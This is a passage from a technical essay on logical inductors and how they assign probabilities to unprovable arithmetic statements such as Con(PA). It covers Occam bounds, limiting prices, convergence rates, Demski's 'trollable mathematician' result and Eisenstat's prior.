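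So no limit-computable coherent assignment over PA gives probability 1 to every true Π1 statement. Each part of the derivation depends on an assumption a designer could drop. Without certainty about every true Π1 statement, T might contain false claims that some program halts and could then be wrong about runs that use the oracle. Without limit-computability, d could not compute T. The derivation does not use traders or the logical induction criterion, so the limitation does not come from counting gains in nonstandard worlds.

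The result is weaker than non-dogmatism in that it implies only that such an assignment is less than certain of some true Π1 statement, while a logical inductor is less than certain of every true Π1 statement that PA cannot prove. But the result also covers methods that start from stronger axioms, such as those of ZFC. An assignment that is coherent over ZFC gives probability 1 to everything PA proves, so its probabilities for arithmetic are also coherent over PA.

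### Sawin and Demski on Π2 statements

A designer could respond by relaxing coherence. Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied this approach in a technical report on a result from a July 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the informal statement of the theorem in the abstract, published in MIRI's *New report* (2014), if a reasoner's probability for each true Π1 statement converges to 1, and the reasoner also has "some plausible coherence properties", then it gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 statements.

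The abstract does not list the coherence properties, but two weak ones are enough for a conclusion of this kind:

- the limiting probability of "there is an x such that ψ(x)" is at least as high as that of any instance;
- the limiting probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to at most 1.

Suppose a computable method has these two properties and its probability for every true Π1 statement tends to 1. By Gödel's technique, there is a sentence λ stating that, for every k and every day m, the method assigns λ a probability below 1/k on some day after m. This is a Π2 statement because a program can compute the probability of λ on any given day.

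Suppose λ is false. Then there are numbers k and m such that the probability of λ is at least 1/k on every day after m. We can check this claim day by day, so it is a true Π1 statement, and the method's probability for it tends to 1. The claim is also an instance of the negation of λ, which says that such k and m exist. By the first property, the probability of the negation therefore tends to 1. By the second, the probability of λ tends to 0, which contradicts the assumption that it stays at or above 1/k.

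Therefore λ is true, and its probability falls below any given positive number infinitely often. If the probability converges, it converges to 0. The sentence is also short, since it contains little more than the text of the program that computes the probabilities.

The argument reaches a different conclusion for a logical inductor over PA, where λ refers to the inductor's own prices. If PA refuted λ, the price of λ would tend to 0, which would make λ true, but PA does not refute true sentences. So PA does not refute λ, and by non-dogmatism the price of λ converges to a positive number, which makes λ false. Then, for some k and some day, the claim that the price of λ stays above 1/k from that day onwards is a true Π1 statement. PA can't prove this claim, because a proof would refute λ, so the inductor's limiting price for it is below 1. This uncertainty about a true Π1 statement is how the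 inductor avoids giving probability 0 to a true sentence.

The purpose of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims is to avoid being certain of the wrong answer, which counts in favour of the logical inductor. A reasoner that gives a true Π1 statement a probability of 60% can still plan for the case where it holds, while one that gives a true Π2 statement probability 0 can't. However, the λ argument guarantees this second failure only for an artificial sentence about the method itself. It doesn't show that the method would give probability 0 to the twin prime conjecture or any other statement that mathematicians care about.

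In *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked whether Sawin's theorem was a special case of a theorem in Gaifman and Snir's 1982 paper. Those who had looked at the paper thought it probably was not. One of them pointed out that Sawin's theorem is about computable distributions, while Gaifman and Snir considered only distributions that are certain of every truth of arithmetic, none of which can be defined in arithmetic.

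### Extending the method of believing until refuted

The twin prime conjecture shows what can go wrong when one tries to extend the method of believing a statement until it is refuted. For any particular number n, "there are no twin primes beyond n" is a Π1 statement, so one can believe it under this method until a larger pair is found.

Suppose the extended method checks one number a day for a new pair of twin primes. The longer it goes without finding one, the higher the probability it assigns to the latest pair being the last. If d days have passed since the latest pair, it gives "there are only finitely many twin primes" a probability of 1 − 1/(d+1) and the twin prime conjecture the remaining 1/(d+1). The conjecture has a probability of 10% after 9 days without a new pair, and 1% after 99 days. When a new pair appears, its probability returns to 100%.

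If there are only finitely many twin primes, the method eventually finds the last pair, and the probability of the conjecture tends to 0, as it should. If there are infinitely many, the probability never converges. It gets arbitrarily close to 0, because there are arbitrarily long stretches of numbers with no primes, but each new pair sends it back to 100%. The method has both weak coherence properties here, and the probability of the true conjecture doesn't converge to 0 only because it doesn't converge at all. The trader from the convergence proof would exploit the method for this reason.

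One could also refuse to assign probabilities to complicated sentences. Arithmetic can define truth for sentences with any fixed number of alternating quantifiers, so Tarski's theorem does not rule out a method restricted to such sentences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* considers and rejects this restriction. To make the probabilities computable, one would have to exclude every sentence whose quantifiers range over all numbers, which would leave out Goldbach's conjecture and most of mathematics.

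### Keeping the condition and giving up computability

Marcus Hutter and his co-authors keep the Gaifman condition but do not require a computable method. They start by asking what probabilities some sentences should have, given the probabilities of others. They build on Gaifman and Snir's theory of probabilities for sentences of arithmetic, and they want a prior (an assignment of probabilities before any evidence) under which evidence can confirm universal laws.

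Demski criticised this approach in Laurent's mailing-list discussion, saying that he and others at the MIRI workshop had considered something similar and decided that the Gaifman condition was "probably a bad idea". Any distribution that meets the condition gets every statement of number theory right once it is conditioned on the basic facts of arithmetic, and no program can approximate such a distribution. He concluded that the condition seemed useless for representing uncertainty about mathematics, and added that Sawin had shown even much more restricted versions lead to bad results.

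Hutter agreed that, conditional on the axioms of PA, his prior gives probability 1 to every statement true of the ordinary numbers, including Gödel's unprovable sentence. But he intended the prior as a model of induction, in which general laws become certain as their instances accumulate, and not as a way to represent uncertainty about true but unprovable statements. Someone unsure whether 1+1=2 could treat the axioms of PA as universal hypotheses and particular sums as data, and the probability would then converge to 1.

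Hutter described the prior as "a theoretical gold standard to approximate and aim at" and compared it to Solomonoff's method of predicting sequences, which is not computable either. He acknowledged that a program can approach Solomonoff's probabilities in the limit, whereas his own prior cannot even be defined in arithmetic. But he argued that his prior is more powerful at induction.

The comparison with Solomonoff offers limited reassurance, because no algorithm approaches Hutter's prior on all sentences, so any practical version has to give up some of its properties. Hutter accepted that the approximation would determine which properties survive, but he maintained that the Gaifman condition has to hold at least for "hypotheses of practical interest", and said he knew of no other method that gets this right.

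## What fixes the price of a universal statement that is never settled?

The limiting price of an independent sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1. The length of the sentence's shortest description narrows this range slightly, and the sentence's logical relations to other sentences narrow it further. Within the remaining range, the price depends on the inductor's design.

### The Occam bounds

Garrabrant and colleagues measure the complexity of a sentence φ by κ(φ), the number of bits in the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print φ. They prove that for every logical inductor there is a constant C > 0 such that

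P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if PA does not refute φ, and

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if PA does not prove φ.

They call these the Occam bounds, because simpler sentences get stronger protection from extreme prices.

The proof of the first bound gives a trader an allowance of 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars for each sentence φ, and these allowances add up to at most $1. For a given k, the trader buys φ only when a share costs less than 1/(k+1) of φ's allowance, and it stops at k+1 shares. Suppose some sentence that PA does not refute has a limiting price below half that threshold. The trader then ends up with k+1 shares of it, which are worth k+1 dollars in some plausible world, and has spent at most $1 in total. If this happened for every k, a weighted combination of the traders would exploit the market. So for some k it never happens, and the constant C in the bound can be 1/(2k+2). A trader cannot compute κ(φ)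 exactly, but it can keep running programs and raise the allowance whenever it finds a shorter one that prints φ.

For a sentence of realistic length, the bounds are extremely weak. Con(PA) has to include a definition of proof in PA, so suppose the shortest program that prints it is 1,000 bits long, the size of 125 characters of plain text. If C were 1, the bounds would only require the limiting price of Con(PA) to lie between 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301), and 1 − 2^(−1,000). Even for a 100-bit sentence, the lower bound would be only about 10^(−30).

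The theorem also gives no value for C, which depends on the inductor and on the choice of universal computer. We could design a computer that prints Con(PA) whenever a program starts with 0, and otherwise passes the rest of the program to the old computer. Con(PA) would then have a complexity of 1 bit. But Garrabrant and colleagues note that changing the computer only changes the constant. Here, the new C might have to be 2^999 times smaller than the old one. Without a value for C, the bounds add nothing to non-dogmatism for any single sentence, but they do limit how quickly prices can approach 0 or 1 across a sequence of increasingly complex sentences.

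### What coherence adds

By coherence, if PA proves that one statement implies another, the first statement's limiting price can't be higher than the second's. A lower bound on the limiting price of a simple statement therefore also applies to any more complex statement it implies. If a 900-bit sentence that PA does not refute implies Con(PA), the lower bound for Con(PA) rises by a factor of 2^100, but only to about 10^(−271).

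The rule that keeps the limiting price of Con(ZFC) from exceeding that of Con(PA) applies to every theory stronger than PA, including each theory in the following sequence. Let PA_1 be PA with the extra axiom Con(PA), let PA_2 be PA_1 with the extra axiom Con(PA_1), and so on. Each theory's consistency implies the consistency of the one before, so the limiting prices of Con(PA), Con(PA_1), Con(PA_2), ... never rise, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that they fall at every step. PA_1 can't prove its own consistency, so "PA is consistent but PA_1 is not" is compatible with PA and has a positive limiting price. This price equals the difference between the limiting prices of Con(PA) and Con(PA_1), and the later differences are positive for the same reason.

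However, the limiting prices of these consistency statements all stay above a single ε > 0. This follows from uniform non-dogmatism, because a program can list the statements and they are all true. The Occam bounds alone would not show this, because the lower bounds they give tend to 0 as the statements become more complex.

Con(ZFC) also sets a minimum price for many other universal statements. Suppose ZFC proves a Π1 statement φ that PA does not prove. If φ had a counterexample, ZFC would also prove, by a finite calculation, that the counterexample holds, and so ZFC would be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that Con(ZFC) implies φ. The limiting price of φ is therefore at least that of Con(ZFC). For example, if someone proved Goldbach's conjecture in ZFC, the conjecture's limiting price over PA would be at least that of Con(ZFC).

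These comparisons restrict how prices relate to each other, but they don't set any one of them.

### Choosing a limiting price in advance

A designer can build a logical inductor whose limiting price for Con(PA) is any chosen fraction strictly between 0 and 1. The method adds one trader to the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues.

The original algorithm includes a version of the kth trader on the list for every whole-dollar budget b, and the combined trader gives each version a weight of 2^(−k−b). These weights limit the combined trader's losses to $2 in any plausible world. The algorithm sets prices so that the combined trader gains at most $1 over all days.

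Suppose the designer wants a limiting price of 70 cents. The extra trader has a weight of 1 and no budget limit. When the price of Con(PA) is p dollars, it buys 0.70 − p shares, or sells if this number is negative. At 60 cents it buys a tenth of a share, and at 90 cents it sells a fifth of a share. That day's trade gains (0.70 − p)(1 − p) dollars in worlds where Con(PA) is true and loses (0.70 − p)p dollars in worlds where it is false. If we give the first outcome a weight of 70% and the second a weight of 30%, the average gain is

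0.70(0.70 − p)(1 − p) − 0.30(0.70 − p)p = (0.70 − p)².

The average gain is never negative, and it is 0 only when the price is exactly 70 cents.

The extra trader can't gain more than $3 in any plausible world, because the whole combination gains at most $1 and the other traders lose at most $2. Con(PA) is independent, so worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false both remain plausible every day. The weighted average of the trader's total gains in the two kinds of world is therefore at most $3. This average equals the sum of (0.70 − p)² over all days so far. Each day the price is at least a cent from 70 cents adds at least 0.0001, so there are at most 30,000 such days. The same reasoning works for any smaller distance, so the price converges to 70 cents.

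The market must also still be a logical inductor. The extra trader can't gain more than $3 in either kind of world, and its average gain is never negative, so it can't lose more than $7 in either. If a trader on the list exploited the market, its gains would grow without limit. The rest of the combination could lose at most $9, so the combined trader's gains would also grow without limit, which the algorithm prevents.

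The argument works only for independent sentences. If PA proved the chosen sentence, it would eventually be true in every plausible world, and nothing would limit the extra trader's losses in those worlds. A designer can therefore use the method to set the price of Con(PA), but can't safely use it for Goldbach's conjecture, since nobody knows whether the conjecture is independent.

### How freely the prices can vary together

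The method extends to several sentences at once. Assume that ZFC is consistent. PA then leaves three possibilities open: PA and ZFC are both consistent, only PA is, or neither is. A designer can give these any positive fractions that add up to 1. If the fractions are 97%, 2% and 1%, the limiting price of Con(PA) is 99 cents and that of Con(ZFC) is 97 cents. If they are 1%, 1% and 98%, the prices are 2 cents and 1 cent. Since both sets of prices are possible, no single constant C in the Occam bounds works for every logical inductor.

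*Universal Inductors* describes a variant of the logical inductor, called a universal inductor, that assigns probabilities to statements about an infinite string of bits, such as "the fifth bit is a 1". Its deductive process releases nothing. For any probability distribution over infinite strings, any finite set of statements about their bits, and any margin of error, there is a universal inductor whose limiting probabilities for those statements are all within that margin of the distribution's. That is, the set of limits is dense in the topology of weak convergence. Conditioning on the axioms of PA extends the result to logical inductors.

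SamEisenstat points out in a forum comment, *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, that there are only countably many inductors, and so only countably many limits. Most distributions are therefore not the limit of any inductor, even though the limits are dense. Similarly, the fractions are dense among the real numbers, because there is one as close as we like to any given number, but most real numbers are not fractions.

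Prices are also more constrained when infinitely many sentences are involved. For any finite list of true Π1 statements that PA can't prove, some logical inductor gives a limiting probability of 99.9% to all of them being true. But no logical inductor gives a positive limiting probability to all the true sentences of arithmetic being true together.

If a logical inductor's limit gave positive probability to every true sentence of arithmetic holding at once, we could find finitely many true sentences such that, conditional on them, this probability is more than one half. Each true sentence would then have a conditional probability above one half, and each false one a probability below it. A program that followed the inductor's prices could therefore guess whether any given sentence was true, and its guesses would eventually settle on the right answer. This would make arithmetical truth definable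 in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. For the same reason, the set of limits is not dense under stricter measures of distance, which compare probabilities for infinitely detailed events as well as for finite lists of statements.

### Is the price a reasonable degree of belief?

One can read the limiting price of an independent statement as the degree of belief a good reasoner would have after unlimited time to think. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that coherence in the limit justifies interpreting prices as probabilities. On the forum LessWrong, the question *Updating on the observations* concerns how the probability of a universal statement should change once its first N instances have turned out true. One answer describes the remaining doubt as uncertainty about whether the inductor is reasoning about the standard numbers or a nonstandard model.

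On another reading, the price reflects the designer's choice of traders and gives nobody else a reason to agree with it. In support of this view, the extra trader sets the price of Con(PA) at 70 cents without using any evidence about PA. The original algorithm, which lacks this arguably contrived trader, also depends on arbitrary choices. Garrabrant and colleagues do not specify the order in which it lists the traders. Under their weights and limits, the first trader on the list, with a budget of $1, can gain at most $12. If that trader buys Con(PA) at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the limiting price can't be much below 1/16,000. In 100th place, the same trader could gain up to about 7.6 × 10^30 dollars, so the price could fall far lower.

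A defender of the first reading can reply that Bayesian reasoners also start from different priors, yet their beliefs aren't meaningless. But Bayesians' disagreements often shrink as they see more evidence. Two logical inductors that disagree about Con(PA) in the limit have already received every theorem of PA, so there is no further evidence to make them agree.

Giving the traders more computing power does not narrow the range of possible limiting prices either. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls the choice of polynomial-time traders "rather arbitrary" and considers traders that may take exponential time. It shows that keeping only an ordinary logical inductor's prices from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (day 2^(2^n) for each n) gives a logical inductor that exponential-time traders can't exploit, relative to a deductive process that runs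 through the same days. Skipping days doesn't change the limit of a price, so every limiting price possible with polynomial-time traders is also possible with exponential-time traders.

Averaging the prices of two logical inductors doesn't always produce a logical inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a counterexample in which the nth sentence is true exactly when the first inductor prices it below 50 cents on day n. The first inductor's prices for these sentences tend to 50 cents. The second inductor can't be exploited by traders with enough time to compute the first one's prices, so its prices approach $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones. The average is about 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 cents for a false one, so a trader can exploit it by buying sentences priced above 50 cents and selling those priced below. PA settles all these sentences,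 so the example concerns daily prices, not limits. SamEisenstat notes that two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages, which can't all be limits of inductors, but leaves open whether averages with fractional weights are.

### The two readings applied to Con(PA)

Most mathematicians have very little doubt that PA is consistent, far less than the Occam bounds allow. Suppose one logical inductor gives Con(PA) a limiting price of 99.99% and another gives it 0.01%. For any computable bound on proof length, both come to assign a probability near 1 to the claim that PA has no proof of a contradiction within that bound. Someone who used the second inductor would therefore do no worse in the long run on bets about whether a particular search will find a contradiction.

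The criterion allows Con(PA) to have a limiting price of 0.01%, which would be strange as a degree of belief that PA is consistent. It would also be hard to act on. A Π1 statement with a positive limiting price is true, so anyone who somehow learned that the limiting price of Con(PA) was 0.01% could conclude with certainty that PA is consistent. Any other positive limiting price would support the same conclusion. The size of the price measures how much probability the inductor gives to models without a nonstandard proof of a contradiction, which is not what mathematicians are confident about.

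People are confident in Con(PA), the statement that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, largely because they regard PA's axioms as true of the ordinary numbers. The deductive process does not output that claim. A designer could add Con(PA) as an axiom, but the resulting certainty would come from the designer's confidence in PA.

The second reading therefore fits Con(PA) better, and the same argument applies to every independent Π1 statement. It doesn't apply to statements that PA settles, since all logical inductors over PA converge to the same price for those. The price of an independent statement can still constrain other prices. An inductor that gives Con(ZFC) a limiting price of 97% must give at least 97% to every Π1 statement that ZFC proves, while one that gives it 1% may price many of those statements far lower.

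## How fast do prices settle, and can the order of proofs mislead them?

A logical inductor's price for each sentence converges, but anyone who consults the market sees only today's price. To know how far to trust it, they would need a rate of convergence, a rule that takes a sentence and a margin of error and gives a day after which the price stays within that margin of its limit.

### Why no program can compute a rate

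No program can compute, for every sentence and every margin, a day by which the sentence's price has settled to within that margin of its limit. If one could, we could compute every limiting price to any accuracy by reading the price on the day the program gives. But the limiting prices are coherent over PA, and no coherent assignment of probabilities over PA is computable.

Even for Π1 statements alone, there can be no computable rate at which prices settle. With one, a program could decide Goldbach's conjecture by running two searches in parallel. One would look for a counterexample, while the other computed the conjecture's limiting price to within a cent, then a tenth of a cent, and so on, until it showed that the limit is above 0. If the conjecture is false, the first search ends. If it is true, PA does not refute it, so its limiting price is positive and the second search ends. The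 same method would decide every Π1 statement, including whether any given program runs forever, and Turing proved that no program can do this.

However, we can compute a limit on how often a price swings. The trader in the convergence proof has at least −0.50 + 0.05V dollars after trading V shares, and each full swing between 40 and 60 cents adds two to V. If this trader comes first on the list in the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, it can gain at most $12, so V is at most 250 and the price can make at most 125 full swings. The limit roughly doubles for each place the trader moves down the list.

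The swings could still be spread over any length of time. If a program could compute the day of the last swing for every sentence and every pair of thresholds, we would have a rate of convergence.

### What the price can be on a single day

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. They call this closure under finite perturbations. For example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its price for every sentence on day 23 is changed to 0.

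The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the price of any single statement on any given day. We could take any logical inductor, set the price of Goldbach's conjecture to 1 cent on each of the first trillion days, and still have a logical inductor, even if the deductive process had released a proof of the conjecture on day 10.

Therefore no rate, computable or not, can hold for all logical inductors at once. For any day proposed for Goldbach's conjecture, some logical inductor has a price far from its limit on the following day. Any given inductor's price for a sentence stays close to its limit after some day, but no program can find that day for every sentence.

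Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm's convergence bounds as poor. The algorithm is slow to find each day's prices because, for every list of prices it tries, it checks the combined trader's profit under every way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. With 50 sentences there are 2^50 labellings, so each list requires more than a quadrillion checks. A designer could speed up the algorithm by allowing only traders that run in, say, n² steps, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that this would make the inductor "dumber", since it would guard against fewer strategies.

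### What is guaranteed along a sequence

The criterion does constrain infinite sequences of statements. Let φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... be an efficiently computable sequence. The preemptive learning theorem concerns the price of the nth statement on day n:

lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf sup_{m ≥ n} P_m(φ_n) as n → ∞.

The supremum on the right is the highest price that φ_n reaches on day n or later, and the lower limit (lim inf) is the highest level that the terms eventually stay above, give or take any small margin. So if the price of every φ_n far enough along the sequence will eventually reach 70 cents, the price of φ_n on day n is already close to 70 cents or higher when n is large. A matching equation covers prices that will fall.

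To see why, suppose that for all large n the price of φ_n eventually reaches 70 cents, but that on infinitely many days n it is still below 60 cents. A trader can buy one share on such a day, sell it when the price reaches 70 cents, and repeat. It gains at least 10 cents each round and never risks more than 60 cents, so it exploits the market. The trader doesn't need to wait for PA to prove or disprove a statement before selling, so the theorem also covers statements independent of PA.

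For example, the limiting prices of the consistency statements for the ever stronger theories PA_1, PA_2, PA_3, ... keep falling but stay above some positive number, so they converge to a positive value c. The price of Con(PA_n) on day n also tends to c, by preemptive learning in both directions.

Prices also come to respect logical relations along sequences of sentences. Let G_n be "every even number above n is the sum of two primes" and H_n be "every odd number above n + 3 is the sum of three primes", for n from 2 upwards. PA proves that G_n implies H_n, just as Goldbach's conjecture implies its counterpart for odd numbers, so the limiting price of H_n is at least that of G_n. On day n, the price of H_n may still be below that of G_n, but a theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call affine coherence shows that any such gap tends to 0 as n grows. The theorem covers every sequence of linear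 inequalities of this kind that can be written down in polynomial time.

### Universal statements that look random

In some sequences of statements, no efficient method can find a pattern in which ones are true. Let d_n be the digit of π at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function, and let U_n be the statement "for every x, x⁵ − x does not end in the digit d_n". Since x⁵ − x always ends in 0 (for example, 2⁵ − 2 = 30 and 3⁵ − 3 = 240), U_n is false if d_n is 0 and true otherwise. PA can settle each U_n by computing the digit, but this soon takes far too long as n grows.

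Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence of decidable sentences (ones that PA proves or refutes) pseudorandom with frequency p if a proportion p of them are true, both overall and in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can pick out. The rule may use the market's prices. They prove that, for such a sequence, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. If the digits d_n are as unpredictable as they seem, the price of U_n on day n tends to 90 cents. The price of each U_n later moves to $1 or $0, once the deductive process has settled the digit.

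If the price kept falling below 85 cents, a trader could buy on those days. Because the days are chosen by a rule based on prices, 90% of the statements bought would be true, and the trader would gain at least 5 cents a share on average. The full proof must also limit how many unsettled shares the trader holds at once.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a related result about calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be true. The result covers any efficiently computable sequence of decidable sentences in which the price of the nth sentence on day n is well inside the range from 75 to 85 cents on infinitely many days. If the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, its limit is between 75% and 85%.

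The proportion of true statements may not converge. Consider statements of the form "x² + x + d is even for every x", which is true exactly when the digit d is even. Arrange them in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, using one unpredictable digit of π for each cluster. A good reasoner gives each statement a probability of 50%. The tenth cluster contains a billion statements, while all the earlier clusters together contain about 111 million, so if the tenth cluster is true, at least 90% of the statements so far are true. If the eleventh is then false, the proportion drops to 10% or less. For such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning arbitrarily close to the right range. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the stronger result that the average error tends to 0 for predictions spaced far enough apart that an efficient program can determine each outcome before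 the next prediction is due.

None of these theorems about frequencies applies to independent statements. Suppose the designer of a logical inductor has set the limiting price of Con(PA) at 30 cents. The limiting prices of Con(PA_1), Con(PA_2) and so on are even lower, so the price of Con(PA_n) on day n tends to a value below 30 cents. But all of these statements are true, as is every independent Π1 statement, so well-calibrated prices on any sequence of them would approach $1. The calibration theorem doesn't rule out the lower prices, because PA decides none of the statements.

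### Is a probability known only in the limit of any use?

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* objects to any probability that a program can only approach in the limit. At any finite stage, we don't know how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. The paper argues that such a probability is as useless to finite beings like us as one that arithmetic cannot define.

One reply is that statistics relies on long-run results too. A candidate's support in a sample is certain to match their true support only as the sample grows without end, but pollsters use samples anyway. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* partly accepts the comparison but notes that statistical theory also provides rates of convergence. With 10,000 randomly chosen voters, for example, the error is usually below one percentage point. No similar guarantee exists for a probability that is only limit-computable.

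The paper builds probabilities by adding sentences to PA one at a time, but objects that the guesses leading to them need not have any useful properties along the way. But a logical inductor's prices must satisfy theorems about the nth statement on day n, often long before a proof arrives.

But those theorems are also asymptotic. They guarantee that for each margin of error there is some day N after which the prices are within the margin, but they don't bound N. No program can compute N in general, even for sentences that PA settles. Suppose a program gave, for every sentence, a day after which its price is above 90 cents if PA proves it and below 10 cents if PA refutes it. We could then check the price after that day to answer "yes" to every theorem, "no" to every refutable sentence, and one or the other to every independent sentence. No program can separate theorems from refutable sentences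 like this, for the same reason that no program can compute a complete consistent extension of PA.

The day-n theorems therefore answer only part of the objection. They show that a logical inductor can't ignore an efficiently computable pattern forever. Someone who has to act on today's price of Goldbach's conjecture still can't know how far that price is from its limit.

### Misleading a Bayesian mathematician with true theorems

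Prices might also depend on which theorems the deductive process releases first. Abram Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* studies this problem for a different kind of reasoner, a mathematician who assigns probabilities by a computable method and uses Bayes' theorem to update on each new theorem. The probabilities respect "and", "or" and "not", and no theorem has probability 0. Demski shows that someone who chooses which theorems to prove can push the mathematician's belief in an undecided sentence up and down as often as they like, without ever saying anything false.

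Let x be the sentence. The manipulator first looks for a theorem t that the mathematician would doubt if x were true, with P(t | x) at most 1/2. Such a theorem must exist, because otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2. If the mathematician's method computes its probabilities exactly, a program could then use them to separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible.

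The manipulator then proves "x implies t" without revealing t itself. This implication is a theorem because t is. Suppose the mathematician gives x a probability of 60% and gives t a probability of 40%, whether or not x is true. The implication rules out the case where x is true and t is false, so the mathematician scales up the remaining probabilities to add to 1.

| Case | Before | After learning "x implies t" |
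|---|---|---|
| x true, t true | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| x true, t false | 0.36 | 0 |
| x false | 0.40 | 0.625 |

The probability of x falls from 60% to 37.5% only because the manipulator revealed the weaker theorem and withheld the stronger one, t. In this example t has no bearing on x, so proving t itself would have left the probability of x at 60%.

To raise the probability of x again, the manipulator finds a refutable sentence c that the mathematician would think at least 50% likely if x were false, and proves "c implies x". This is also a theorem, since a false sentence implies anything. The proof rules out the cases where c is true and x is false. If those cases make up half of the 0.625 probability that x is false, the probability of x becomes 0.375/(0.375 + 0.3125), or about 55%.

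Each step either cuts the odds of x at least in half or at least doubles them. Starting from even odds, ten steps down would leave x with a probability below 0.1%. As long as x keeps some probability, the manipulator can repeat both kinds of step forever and prevent the mathematician's belief from converging. The method also works on sentences that will eventually be proved or disproved in PA, so the mathematician could be almost certain that Goldbach's conjecture was false just before seeing a proof of it.

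Demski compares this to learning that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who finds that conclusion hard to believe may lose some confidence in the axiom. He mainly worries that mathematicians might mislead themselves in the same way by the order in which they happen to look at proofs.

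He also proved a version in which the mathematician updates on the fact that PA proves t, instead of on t itself. He had hoped this rule would let a reasoner revise its beliefs in a way its earlier self would endorse. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he wrote that the result cast doubt on the assumptions behind the rule.

### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior that resists this manipulation. Demski described it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in January 2018. The prior uses a fixed probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. The mathematician imagines that nature reveals an endless sequence of sentences drawn from μ, skipping any that contradict earlier ones in propositional logic. The prior probability of a sentence x is the probability that x appears somewhere in the sequence.

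When someone proves a theorem, the mathematician updates both on its truth and on the fact that it came next in the sequence. However many consequences of x have already appeared, x could still be drawn next, so its probability stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not x) until the revealed theorems settle it. If μ gives x and its negation a 1% chance each, no order of proofs can push the probability of x below 1% or above 99% before then. Demski's mathematician would fall from 50% to below 1% after the odds halved seven times.

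The probability of x also converges. Consider a finite set of sentences that the revealed theorems will never settle, large enough that x or its negation will almost certainly be drawn before any unsettled sentence outside the set. The set has finitely many combinations of truth values (1,024 for ten sentences), so after some day the theorems have ruled out every combination they will ever rule out. Later theorems can then hardly change the probability of x. The limit depends only on which theorems eventually appear, not on their order. If they include all the theorems of PA, the limit is coherent over PA.

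A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn version of the argument, objected that the protection is weak for most sentences. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more, and a manipulator has more room to move the probabilities of all the others. Another commenter asked whether beliefs between the two bounds mean anything, and was told that they still converge. The prior also models every new theorem as a draw from μ, so updating it never takes into account that someone is selecting the theorems.

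### Why a logical inductor's prices converge in any order

The convergence theorem holds for every deductive process, including one designed to mislead. For example, a manipulator could look at each day's prices before choosing which theorems to release next. If a program makes those choices, the process is still computable, because a program also computes the prices. The trader that buys low and sells high profits from every swing, whichever theorems caused it. When this trader comes first on the algorithm's list, the limit of 125 swings between 40 and 60 cents applies to every order of proofs.

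Demski's argument doesn't apply to a logical inductor because the inductor's prices on one day need not be a Bayesian update of the previous day's. The inductor can also learn to predict the manipulator's theorems. If an efficient program can write down the manipulator's nth theorem t_n, the price of t_n on day n tends to $1 by provability induction. Proving that x implies t_n then gives almost no new evidence about x. If the manipulator needs a long search to find each theorem, the argument from provability induction fails, but the price of x still converges.

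The order of proofs can still affect a logical inductor in two ways. If PA proves or disproves a statement, its price has the same limit in every order, but the price may be badly wrong the day before the proof appears. If the statement is independent, the convergence theorem guarantees that the price has a limit under each order, but not that the limits agree. For example, the theorem allows the price of Con(PA) to tend to 70 cents under one order and 40 cents under another. Eisenstat's prior would give the same limit under both.

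## What can a designer change, and at what cost?

A logical inductor over PA gives every true Π1 statement that PA cannot prove a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1. A designer who wants to change this can strengthen the axioms, add truths from an outside source, replace some of the probabilities, or stop assigning probabilities to such statements.

### Adding axioms

The simplest change is to add Con(PA) to the axioms. The deductive process then outputs it, and its probability tends to 1, as does the probability of everything that follows from it. But the enlarged theory, PA_1, can't prove its own consistency, so the limiting probability of Con(PA_1) is still strictly between 0 and 1. Adding Con(PA_1) gives PA_2, which can't prove Con(PA_2). A designer can add the whole sequence at once, because a program can list it, but the consistency of the resulting theory is another Π1 statement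 that the theory can't prove. Switching to ZFC settles much more, including Goodstein's theorem, but not Con(ZFC).

One commenter in the forum discussion *Results from MIRI's December workshop* argues that this regress is no reason to avoid any particular theory. A theory T is always weaker than T plus Con(T), so the objection would rule out every theory that proves only truths, including PA.

Each new axiom depends on the designer's judgement, which can be wrong. Suppose a designer adds Goldbach's conjecture because the search up to 4 × 10^18 found no counterexample, but the first counterexample is 10^30. PA refutes the conjecture, so the enlarged theory is inconsistent, and the deductive process eventually contains a contradiction. From that day on, no world is plausible, so there are no more plausible assessments of a trader's net worth. No trader's gains can then be unlimited, so any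 prices satisfy the logical induction criterion, and the criterion no longer guarantees anything useful about them.

### Conditioning on an axiom

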